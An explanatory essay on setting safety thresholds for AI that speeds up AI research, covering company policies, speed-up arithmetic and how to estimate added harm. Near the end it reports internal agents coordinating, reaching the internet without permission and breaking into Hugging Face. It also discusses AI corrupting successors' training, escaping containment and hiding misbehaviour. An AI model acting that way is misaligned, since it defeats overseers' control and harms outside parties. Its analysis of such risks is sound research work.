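# Setting pass/fail thresholds for AI capabilities whose main harm is speeding up other harms

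## What does it mean for an AI capability to be dangerous because it speeds up other dangers?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities, and most have published rules that link the results to safeguards. Some of these abilities, such as talking a beginner through making a known biological weapon, can do harm directly. Others are dangerous mainly because they bring further dangers forward, and the leading example is AI that does AI research. Writing better training code does no direct harm, but faster research may produce models that are better at designing weapons, breaking into computer systems or escaping human control. Those models may arrive years earlier than they otherwise would have, before anyone has worked out how to deal with them.

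An *accelerating capability* is one whose main harm is that it makes other dangerous capabilities or harms arrive sooner. With a *direct-harm capability*, someone can use the ability to cause the harm itself. Developers want pass/fail thresholds for models, which are much harder to set for accelerating capabilities than for direct-harm ones.

### Help with a weapon, help with research

A model meets one of the biology and chemistry thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic technical background) create a known threat. OpenAI (2026) still treats that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

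The path from this ability to dead people is short enough to write down. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split a biological attack into six stages: choosing an agent, getting hold of it, enhancing it, formulating it as a weapon, delivering it and evading detection. In the simplest version the attack fails if any stage fails, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Expected harm per year is then

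number of attempts × chance of success × harm per successful attack.

A model that helps with one stage raises one factor in the product. To use invented numbers, if a novice's chance of getting through the planning stage rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance of clearing everything after it stays at 1%, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Nobody has good values for biology, as Anterola and colleagues concede, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. An evaluator who uses this formula still knows which numbers are missing.

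An AI agent could carry out AI research without any step directly harming anyone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this research as coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An agent inside an AI company could do all of this. It could propose a change to the way the next model learns, write the code, run a small trial overnight, plot the results and queue the next trial before the human researchers arrive in the morning.

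The worry about automated AI research is what the resulting models could do. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes cycles in which each new model boosts the next with minimal human oversight. Amazon sets its threshold for automated AI research at the point where AI can fully automate the making of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) that will pose severe risk. Its examples of severe risk are faster development of enhanced weapons and of hacking methods, which Amazon's thresholds for weapons and hacking already cover.

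Anterola and colleagues observe that automated AI research has no single pathway to harm but could worsen many other risks, including the concentration of power and the loss of control over AI systems. They give two mechanisms. Defences built against today's models may not keep up with threats from newer ones, and models produced by very fast research may be harder for people to understand. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls such an ability a "cross-cutting risk factor". Faster research could also reduce risks, since it brings benefits and defences sooner too, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether the overall effect is good or bad.

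Very few dangerous capabilities only cause harm directly or only speed up other harms. OpenAI's threshold for hacking is mostly about direct harm, but the company also notes that a model able to break out of its technical restraints could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and limit every other risk. AI research stands out because nearly all of its danger comes from the other dangers it brings closer.

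The same logic applies to research in fields other than AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it expects such research to suit the current strengths of AI systems and finds this capability easier to assess there than in the other fields. It also argues that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

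Google's framework helps explain why a model's effect on AI research is easier to assess than its help with weapons. When a company tests for weapons help, it has to allow for outsiders who may try harder than its own testers to get dangerous material out of the model. Google does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, so it can use its own record of speeding up that research as evidence. Automated weapons research is harder for an AI company to observe, but that doesn't make it less dangerous.

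### What a threshold is

A *threshold* is a level of capability, speed or risk, set in advance, that calls for a stated response when crossed, such as tighter security around the model or a halt to its release. Much of its value comes from being set in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

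Older industries often define safety limits in terms of harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Limits like these, on the likelihood and severity of harm, are called *risk thresholds*.

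A *capability threshold* names something a model can do, such as guiding a novice to a working pathogen, and leaves the amount of harm implicit. An *outcome threshold* starts from the harm. The developer lists outcomes it will not tolerate, writes scenarios that could lead to each, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable any of them, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meta's policy works this way. One of its outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and in one scenario for that outcome, small groups of such people reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Some laws also use *compute thresholds*, which count the calculations used to train a model. These are easy to measure but are a poor guide to danger, and Koessler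 and colleagues would use them only as a first filter.

Most developers have settled on capability thresholds. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found them in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Automated AI research was one of the three threats those policies most often covered, along with biological weapons and hacking. Developers use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate. Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on risk because they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such history, so estimates of its risk are unreliable, but a tester can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled. As a compromise, they propose deciding how much risk is acceptable,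 using a model of the pathways to harm to find the capability at which risk would exceed that level, and then testing mainly for that capability.

This compromise fails for an accelerating capability because the link between the capability and harm is so hard to model. Anterola and colleagues judge that nobody can currently model the pathways from automated AI research to harm, because such automation has never happened before. They therefore base their proposed threshold for this category on how fast AI is improving, though they still use expected harm for hacking and biology. OpenAI's framework has the same problem. A capability belongs in the company's most closely watched categories only if it has an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm and there are tests that closely track the potential for that harm. AI self-improvement is one of these categories, yet OpenAI describes its risk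 as "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with consequences that are hard to predict. The concern is sensible, but it fits the company's own criteria poorly.

### Uplift, indicators and pace

*Uplift* is how much more, or how much faster, people achieve with an AI system than without it or with an older one. For help with weapons, Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has run uplift trials in biology, and Anterola and colleagues report scores on laboratory protocols of 1.82 times the baseline with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with the later Opus 4.5, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The samples were small and the figures had no error ranges, so the apparent increase may be noise. In AI research, the uplift goes to researchers, and the *labour speed-up* is the factor by which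 AI multiplies their effective work.

A *leading indicator* of acceleration is a sign that a speed-up is coming, such as a model that does well on research tasks. A *lagging indicator* is a sign that a speed-up has already happened, such as a steeper trend in what new models can do. OpenAI uses both labels in its highest threshold for self-improvement, with a superhuman research agent as the leading indicator and much faster improvement from one model generation to the next as the lagging one. Leading indicators leave time to act, but they require more guessing than lagging ones about what the ability will do in practice. Lagging indicators miss what the newest model will add because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the progress that went into that model happened before it was there to help.

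The *pace of progress* is how fast overall AI capability improves, measured against a stated baseline period. At double the pace, AI improves as much in one year as it would have in two years at the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues insist that the baseline stay fixed. If evaluators kept updating it, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and progress could become many times faster without ever appearing to break the trend.

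The choice of baseline matters when comparing headlines with a threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an analysis by METR found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Anthropic's own threshold, as restated in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Twice last year's rate is not necessarily twice that older rate, and could be more.

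### From faster tasks to added harm

The argument that automated AI research is dangerous runs through five stages:

faster tasks → more research output → faster software progress → faster overall progress → added harm.

Suppose a model writes in an hour the experiment code that used to take an engineer a day. Whether the engineer's team gets more research done also depends on the time it spends choosing what to try, waiting for chips and checking the model's work for mistakes. More research speeds up *software progress* (improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods) only if the extra experiments produce useful results, and experiments need computing power. Overall progress also depends on how quickly that computing power grows, so doubling the rate of software progress less than doubles the overall rate. The harm depends on whether defences, safety research and public institutions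 speed up as well.

Each link between stages needs its own estimate, and evidence for one link does not carry over to the next. Chan and colleagues note that most existing tests cover software engineering and omit other parts of research, such as finding good ideas, and that it is unclear how much high scores translate into real productivity. Even careful writers can confuse the stages. Early in 2026 Anthropic described AI that would compress two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Anthropic clarified the wording in April, and its current policy has a footnote explaining that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

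The harm that justifies a threshold comes at the end of this chain, but testing has to happen near the beginning, because by the time the damage was measurable there might be no time left to respond. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, and OpenAI expects that a major acceleration could leave its present oversight unable to identify new risks. Evaluators therefore measure performance on tasks, research output and, with more difficulty, the pace of progress. Even for these, a policy can set a precise threshold without a way to test it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults an earlier Anthropic policy for putting a number on "dramatic acceleration" without indicating how the company would measure it.

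A model can also cross a capability threshold while the catastrophic risk it poses is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is supposed to trigger while the risk is still low, but a reader who sees only that a model "failed" could easily take it for a finding of danger.

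Outsiders also have trouble assessing the speedup itself, because evidence about it is useful to anyone who wants to go faster. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what they had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain how to put it together.

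## How does a faster task become faster AI progress?

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of overall progress, but researchers notice the time they save on individual tasks, such as a morning's work that now takes an hour. Evaluators use simple arithmetic and a few assumptions from economics to estimate the change in pace from the hours saved. Few people dispute the arithmetic, but reasonable choices among the assumptions can change the estimate tenfold.

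### Working back from a doubled pace

A common measure of overall progress is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from software progress. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the calculations, effective compute triples, as it would with three times as many chips.

A footnote to Anthropic's policy gives the example of a baseline year in which compute grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times more efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the pace, two years' growth happens in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

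If AI speeds up only the software half, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. Compute still grows 3 times a year, so software has to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is three ordinary years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3).

A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is realistic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Another team found about a 3-fold improvement per year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4-fold.

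The general rule, with *s* as software's share of baseline progress, is

overall speed-up = *s* × software speed-up + (1 − *s*).

In Anthropic's example the share is one half, and tripling software progress gives ½ × 3 + ½ = 2.

The next step back is from software progress to the people who produce it. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as their own time. Economists often combine two such inputs in a *Cobb-Douglas* function:

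research output = labour^*a* × experiment compute^(1 − *a*).

The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. Doubling both inputs doubles the output. If the two inputs matter equally, *a* is one half, and doubling labour alone multiplies output by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. Tripling output through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times the labour. On these assumptions, AI has to make researchers nine times faster to double the pace of overall progress.

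Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, does the same calculation for the doubling that METR reported. She estimates that the necessary software speed-up is 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the doubling and how much AI contributed to it are uncertain. Squaring that range gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. These figures describe researchers who think, read and type that many times faster. Hiring nine times as many people would achieve much less, because people in large teams slow each other down.

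Both the software share and the exponent are guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put software at two fifths of progress in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he had moved to about two thirds. There he prefers an exponent of 0.55 for labour but finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The labour speed-up needed to double overall progress varies widely across that range:

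| Software's share of progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up if *a* = 0.7 | if *a* = 0.5 | if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 3.5× | 6× | 12× | 65× |
| 1/2 | 3× | 4.8× | 9× | 39× |
| 2/3 | 2.5× | 3.7× | 6.3× | 21× |

Greenblatt's preferred values give 5.3, and he reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about 8.

Anthropic's own estimate is far higher. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, it said technical staff had reported that the model made them about 4 times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", so around 40 times, but it did not publish the numbers behind that estimate. The table reaches 40 only when labour counts for little and compute for a lot. Greenblatt is very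 sceptical of the estimate. His own formula turns a fortyfold labour speed-up into overall progress more than 5 times as fast, though 40 is a little beyond the range in which he trusts it.

### Ideas get harder to find

The calculation so far assumes that a given amount of research always produces the same amount of progress. In practice, researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work.

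Before AI helped much, companies kept the pace of progress roughly steady as the easy ideas ran out by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. When AI speeds up research, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. Cotra points out that the speed-up from AI then has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

This can add up quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each tripling of software efficiency makes the next one take 20% more research. At the old pace of one tripling a year, research output has to grow 20% a year, which hiring and new chips supply. At three times the pace, a company is two triplings ahead of its old path after a year, so it needs 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.3 times the research output it would have needed on that path. If labour and compute count equally, that takes about 19 times the labour, up from 9 times at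 the start. After two years it takes about 39 times.

Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's labour speed-up is about 10 after several months of faster progress. She calls this very uncertain, but notes that it fits informal reports of about 12 from the company's staff. Greenblatt's 5.3 excludes diminishing returns, so it is comparable to Cotra's 4 to 9 for the start of a doubling, not to her 10.

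Diminishing returns also make labour speed-up an awkward basis for a threshold. An AI system that makes researchers nine times faster might double the pace of progress this year but less than double it next year, even if the system doesn't change.

### From a labour speed-up to overall progress

An evaluator with a new model has to run the calculation in the other direction, starting from what the model does for researchers. For a threefold labour speed-up, Greenblatt's formula in *A breakdown of AI capability levels* is

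overall speed-up = 2/5 × (2 × (1 − compute tax) + 1) + 3/5.

The 1 inside the brackets is the normal rate of software progress, and a threefold speed-up adds 2 to it. The "compute tax" is the share of that addition lost to waiting for experiments. The 3/5 is progress from other sources, mainly bigger training runs, which is unchanged. Overall progress is 1.8 times as fast with no tax, 1.6 times as fast with a 25% tax, which was Greenblatt's guess, and 1.4 times as fast with a 50% tax.

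If software's share is one half instead of two fifths, the same three cases give 2, 1.75 and 1.5. With no compute tax, the same AI system exactly doubles the pace if the share is one half, but falls short of doubling it if the share is two fifths. The share is an assumption about where past progress came from, which evaluators cannot check by testing the model.

Greenblatt expects the tax to rise with the speed-up, with little of the first doubling of labour lost to waiting and more of later doublings. He estimated that a tenfold labour speed-up would make overall progress about 3.2 times as fast, which implies a tax near 40%. He also offered the square root of the labour speed-up as a reasonable starting guess for software progress. That rule gives a much lower figure of 1.9 for the tenfold case.

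His newer formula replaces the tax with the exponent of 0.55. A fourfold labour speed-up then makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and, because software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast. However, Greenblatt did not believe Anthropic's staff were working four times as fast. His best guess in the Redwood Research post was a labour speed-up of 1.55, which gives an overall speed-up of just under 1.2.

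He had reached a similar figure shortly before, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), by considering engineering alone. He guessed that AI tools were worth as much to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times faster, but that overall progress had sped up only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain shrinks at each stage between faster engineering and overall progress, and he attributed perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to better algorithms.

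Greenblatt's estimate of the speed-up now looks too low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year in which METR measured about 2. The formula may still be sound, since a labour speed-up much larger than he guessed would also explain the gap, and the models had improved since April. But anyone relying on this method before METR's study would have placed Anthropic well short of its threshold.

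### When only half the job gets faster

These formulas treat research labour as a single quantity, although AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing code and four hours deciding what to try and reading results, and every piece of work needs both in fixed proportion. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, what used to be a day's work takes four and a half hours, and the engineer's output rises to about 1.8 times what it was. Even if the coding took no time at all, the other four hours of work would remain, so faster coding can at most double the engineer's output.

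If AI speeds up a share *p* of the job without limit, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *p*) times its original level. Automating 90% of the work allows at most a tenfold increase, and automating 99% allows at most a hundredfold increase, so at high levels of automation the gain depends almost entirely on the few tasks left to people.

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compares them to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other. At the other extreme, two kinds of work can replace each other like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas function lies between these extremes. Under it, if a researcher spends half the job on coding, an eightfold rise in code output multiplies their total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which is more than fixed proportions allow. This can happen because people work differently when code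 is quick to produce. For example, a researcher who used to spend an afternoon choosing between five versions of an experiment can now have all five written and run.

Kwa thinks fixed proportions are ruled out at Anthropic because code per person has risen eightfold there, and under fixed proportions it could not have more than doubled. The argument assumes that people spend their time where it helps research most and that the new code is as useful as the old. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The evidence still seems good enough to reject fixed proportions, the strictest form of bottleneck, but it does not show how much the extra code is worth.

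### Can labour replace computing power?

Whether labour can substitute for compute matters more because AI can multiply labour within months, while new data centres take years to build. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, a large speed-up in their work will also speed up software progress. Otherwise, they will spend the time they save waiting for experimental results.

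Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. At 0 the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, at 1 the function is Cobb-Douglas, and above 1 each can readily replace the other. Below 1, there is a ceiling on what labour can achieve without more compute. If the two inputs carry equal weight, the figures are:

| σ | Most that unlimited labour can do to research output | Labour speed-up needed to triple it |
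|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2× | impossible |
| 0.67 | 4× | 42× |
| 1 | no limit | 9× |
| 2.58 | no limit | 5.8× |

With σ at 0.5, the pace of software progress could at most double. In Anthropic's example, overall progress would then stay below 1.5 times its old pace however good the AI became at research, so the company would never cross its threshold this way.

More thinking can save compute by helping researchers design better experiments, choose more carefully which ones to run, and use small trials in place of large ones. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to do a large run. Anthropic gives this as one reason why its staff's productivity gains do not translate directly into progress. Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running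 time of experiments as the main limit on what abundant AI labour could do. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from what companies bought, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour replace each other easily, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

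Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to reflect the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. In that case, what matters is how many near-full-size experiments a company can afford, and the price of each rose faster than wages. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

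The data are not good enough to show which estimate is right. The headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. The figure for research compute is weaker still. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant, when that number is one of the inputs being studied. The first estimate has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ enormously, which should not have happened if the first estimate's model were right.

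Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for changes of less than about thirtyfold. That is a reasonable working assumption for a threshold at double the pace, but it is a judgement, and the table shows that the results depend heavily on it. If σ is two thirds instead of 1, the labour needed to triple software progress rises from 9 times to 42 times.

The dispute matters even more beyond the threshold, because it affects whether research could keep speeding itself up without new chips. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, who then improve the software further. Whitfill and Wu consider this kind of runaway acceleration plausible if σ is above 1 and ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, compute limits total research effort, and the acceleration would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances,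 which they consider fairly implausible.

Estimates for complete automation are correspondingly wide. Forethought used surveys of researchers and a simple Cobb-Douglas model to estimate that AI able to do all AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress would be 1.5 to 16.5 times as fast, with a median of 4.5, so even complete automation might not double the overall pace.

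### Two times what?

People say "2x" about labour, about software progress and about overall progress. Using the simplest assumptions (software is half of progress, labour and compute count equally in research, and ideas get no harder to find), the three claims compare like this:

| What has doubled | Labour speed-up | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' effective work | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
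| Software progress | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| Overall progress | 9× | 3× | 2× |

Even specialists can confuse research progress with overall progress. Kwa estimates that a labour speed-up of about 3.5 would reach Anthropic's threshold, while Greenblatt, whose exponents Kwa used, estimates 5.3. The figures differ because Kwa's is the speed-up that doubles research progress, while Greenblatt's doubles overall progress, which includes the contribution of larger training runs. Anthropic's current policy refers to the aggregate capabilities of AI, so on these exponents 5.3 is the better match.

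Two thresholds with different numbers can be equivalent. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed treating AI as very dangerous once it could triple the pace of software progress, with a warning at double. If half of a company's progress comes from software, tripling the pace of software progress doubles the overall pace, which is Anthropic's threshold. Davidson's warning would come at 1.5 times the overall pace.

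It also matters whether the figure counts only what AI adds, because experiment compute grows too. Kwa calculates that if compute rose eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times faster, research would run about 5 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. AI would contribute a factor of 2 to that speedup. The total speedup is more relevant to whether safety work can keep up, while AI's contribution is more relevant to whether a feedback loop is starting.

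The first figure in the chain, the speedup that researchers report for themselves, is the hardest to interpret. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, engineers might say their current work would take 3 to 20 times longer without AI. But this overstates their gain, because they have moved towards tasks that AI does well, including some that weren't worth doing before. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster engineers would have to work without AI to be willing to give it up. His guess for early 2026 was 1.6 times as fast. An engineer could therefore truthfully report doing this week's work ten times faster, even if the company's overall progress had sped up by less than a fifth.

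## How much harm does faster progress add, and how can it be counted only once?

The harm from faster AI progress depends on what arrives early and whether anyone is ready for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes two routes from automated AI research to serious harm: dangers arrive sooner, and people oversee the research less. Early arrival is easier to quantify, but it is also easy to count twice because the evaluator has often already listed the harm that arrives early.

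### The time left to prepare

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a sharp acceleration would leave less time to adapt to a danger or to avoid it, for instance by agreeing not to develop some capability. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how to convert that lost time into added risk.

Suppose that AI able to design a dangerous new virus is due in 24 months, and a defence against such viruses is due in 30. Once the capability exists, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% for each year without the defence. The gap is 6 months, so the total risk is 1%.

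Now suppose automated research doubles the pace of the dangerous capability but does not speed up the defence. The dangerous capability arrives in 12 months, the gap grows to 18 months, and the total risk is 3%. The accelerating capability accounts for the extra 2 percentage points.

If the defence doubles its pace as well, it arrives in 15 months. The gap shrinks to 3 months and the risk to 0.5%, half what it was before anything sped up. Faster progress can therefore raise the risk or lower it, and an evaluator who measures only the pace of capabilities can't tell which. In general,

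total risk = yearly risk × (time to defence ÷ defence speed-up − time to capability ÷ capability speed-up),

or zero if the defence comes first. With the capability arriving twice as fast, the result depends on the defence as follows:

| Defence speed-up | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 18 months | 3% |
| 1.25× | 12 months | 2% |
| 1.67× | 6 months | 1% |
| 2× | 3 months | 0.5% |
| 2.5× | none | 0% |

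The defence has to run about 1.67 times as fast just to keep the risk where it started.

Each further doubling of the pace adds less harm. If the capability came ten times as fast and the defence no faster, the gap would be 27.6 months and the risk 4.6%. The risk could never pass 5%, because the defence still arrives in month 30. The first doubling adds 2 points, and any further acceleration adds at most 2 more.

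That ceiling applies to one threat, but very fast progress would also bring forward others that nobody has started preparing for because they looked decades away. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that returns to research stay at the levels estimated from past data and that no other bottleneck appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of "extreme planning challenges" for institutions if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next one easier.

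The result also depends on how long a period the assessment covers. When capability and defence both advance twice as fast, the total risk in the example falls from 1% to 0.5%. But the risk within the next 24 months rises from zero to 0.5%, because at the slower pace the capability would only just have arrived by then.

### Will the defence speed up too?

How much harm faster progress adds depends on the threat. In hacking, attack and defence are both largely digital, so Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI could speed up both without either falling behind. In biology, defence is more likely to fall behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time.

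In the example, suppose that 12 of the defence's 30 months go to research and the other 18 to factories and distribution. If AI doubles the pace of the research alone, the defence arrives in 24 months and the risk is 2%. Even instant research would leave the 18 months of physical work, and the risk would be 1%, the same as without any acceleration.

Safety research may also lag behind capabilities research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues suggest that safety is harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers can't easily tell whether a new safety method works. They also point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. Rushed governments may make bad choices, such as passing restrictions that nobody can enforce.

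They also see grounds for hope. If AI becomes good at forecasting attacks before it becomes good at helping with weapons, automated research could leave defenders better off, and rapid progress could also push governments to act. Defence seems likely to keep up best where it consists of software and worst where it needs laboratories, factories or legislation. This is a judgement about types of work, since nobody has measured how much defence speeds up against each threat.

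Reduced oversight can raise the yearly risk as well as lengthen the gap. As people do less of the research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that AI systems with unwanted goals could then corrupt the training of their successors or break out of the environments meant to contain them. They cite an incident in which OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 internal agents on hacking tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

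If weaker oversight raised the yearly risk in the example from 2% to 3%, the 18-month gap would carry a risk of 4.5% instead of 3%. The extra 1.5 percentage points would not show up in any forecast of arrival dates.

### One harm in two rows

Suppose a company lists its risks in a table. The biology team includes the acceleration in its estimate, so it enters 3% for the virus. The team that studies automated research calculates that acceleration accounts for 2 of those points, and enters 2% in a separate row. The table adds up to 5%, although the risk is 3%.

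Both teams are right. Removing the acceleration would lower the risk by 2 points, and removing the ability to design viruses would lower it by all 3. These figures show how much each fix would achieve, which a company needs to know when it decides where to focus its effort. But they overlap, because 2 of the points depend on both causes, and removing either cause removes them.

Shares also add up to more than 100% whenever causes multiply. Suppose that AI help doubles the pace of progress and extra chips multiply it by 1.5, so together they triple it. Without the AI help, the pace would be 1.5 times the original instead of 3, so AI accounts for 1.5 of the 2 extra units, or 75%. Without the extra chips, the pace would be 2 times the original, so the chips account for 50%, and the shares total 125%. An evaluator who wants them to total 100% has to split the overlap by some convention. One convention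 is to average each cause's share over the two possible orders, AI first and chips first, which gives 62.5% to AI and 37.5% to chips.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. That leaves 20% for everything else only if any overlap between causes is split among them. If 80% is the part that would vanish without AI, other causes could account for well over 20%, because some of that part may depend on them too.

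Risk reports mostly use words instead of percentages, which prevents readers from counting the same harm twice when adding percentages but makes it unclear which rating includes a given harm. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It also wrote that automated AI research could put "a very broad set of risks on the table", including the others in the report. If AI research led to a weapon being developed sooner, a reader couldn't tell how much of that danger each rating includes.

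Harm can also be left out of both rows. Anthropic gave automated research a low rating mainly because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far from able to automate the work fully. It also estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady. But in the example, doubling the pace triples the risk, and the pace can double without full automation. METR (2026) reviewed that part of Anthropic's report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion.

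Risk can also be counted more than once when companies' estimates are added together. Anthropic distinguishes between *marginal* risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and *absolute* risk, which the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies each published an absolute figure, adding those figures would count the industry's risk five times.

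### Counting AI's help twice

Double-counting can start when evaluators choose a baseline, before anyone estimates harm. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Anthropic, each engineer's code output was constant through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when its model Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures showing that the AI share of the company's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. So about half of METR's baseline period already included some AI help, although probably little in early 2025.

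AI help during the baseline period makes the later speed-up look smaller. Suppose AI raised the pace of progress from 1 to 1.25 during that period and has since raised it to 2.5. Progress is now twice as fast as the baseline but 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's policy specifies a baseline without significant AI contributions, so a speed-up of just under 2 times, measured against METR's baseline period, would not show that the company was below its threshold.

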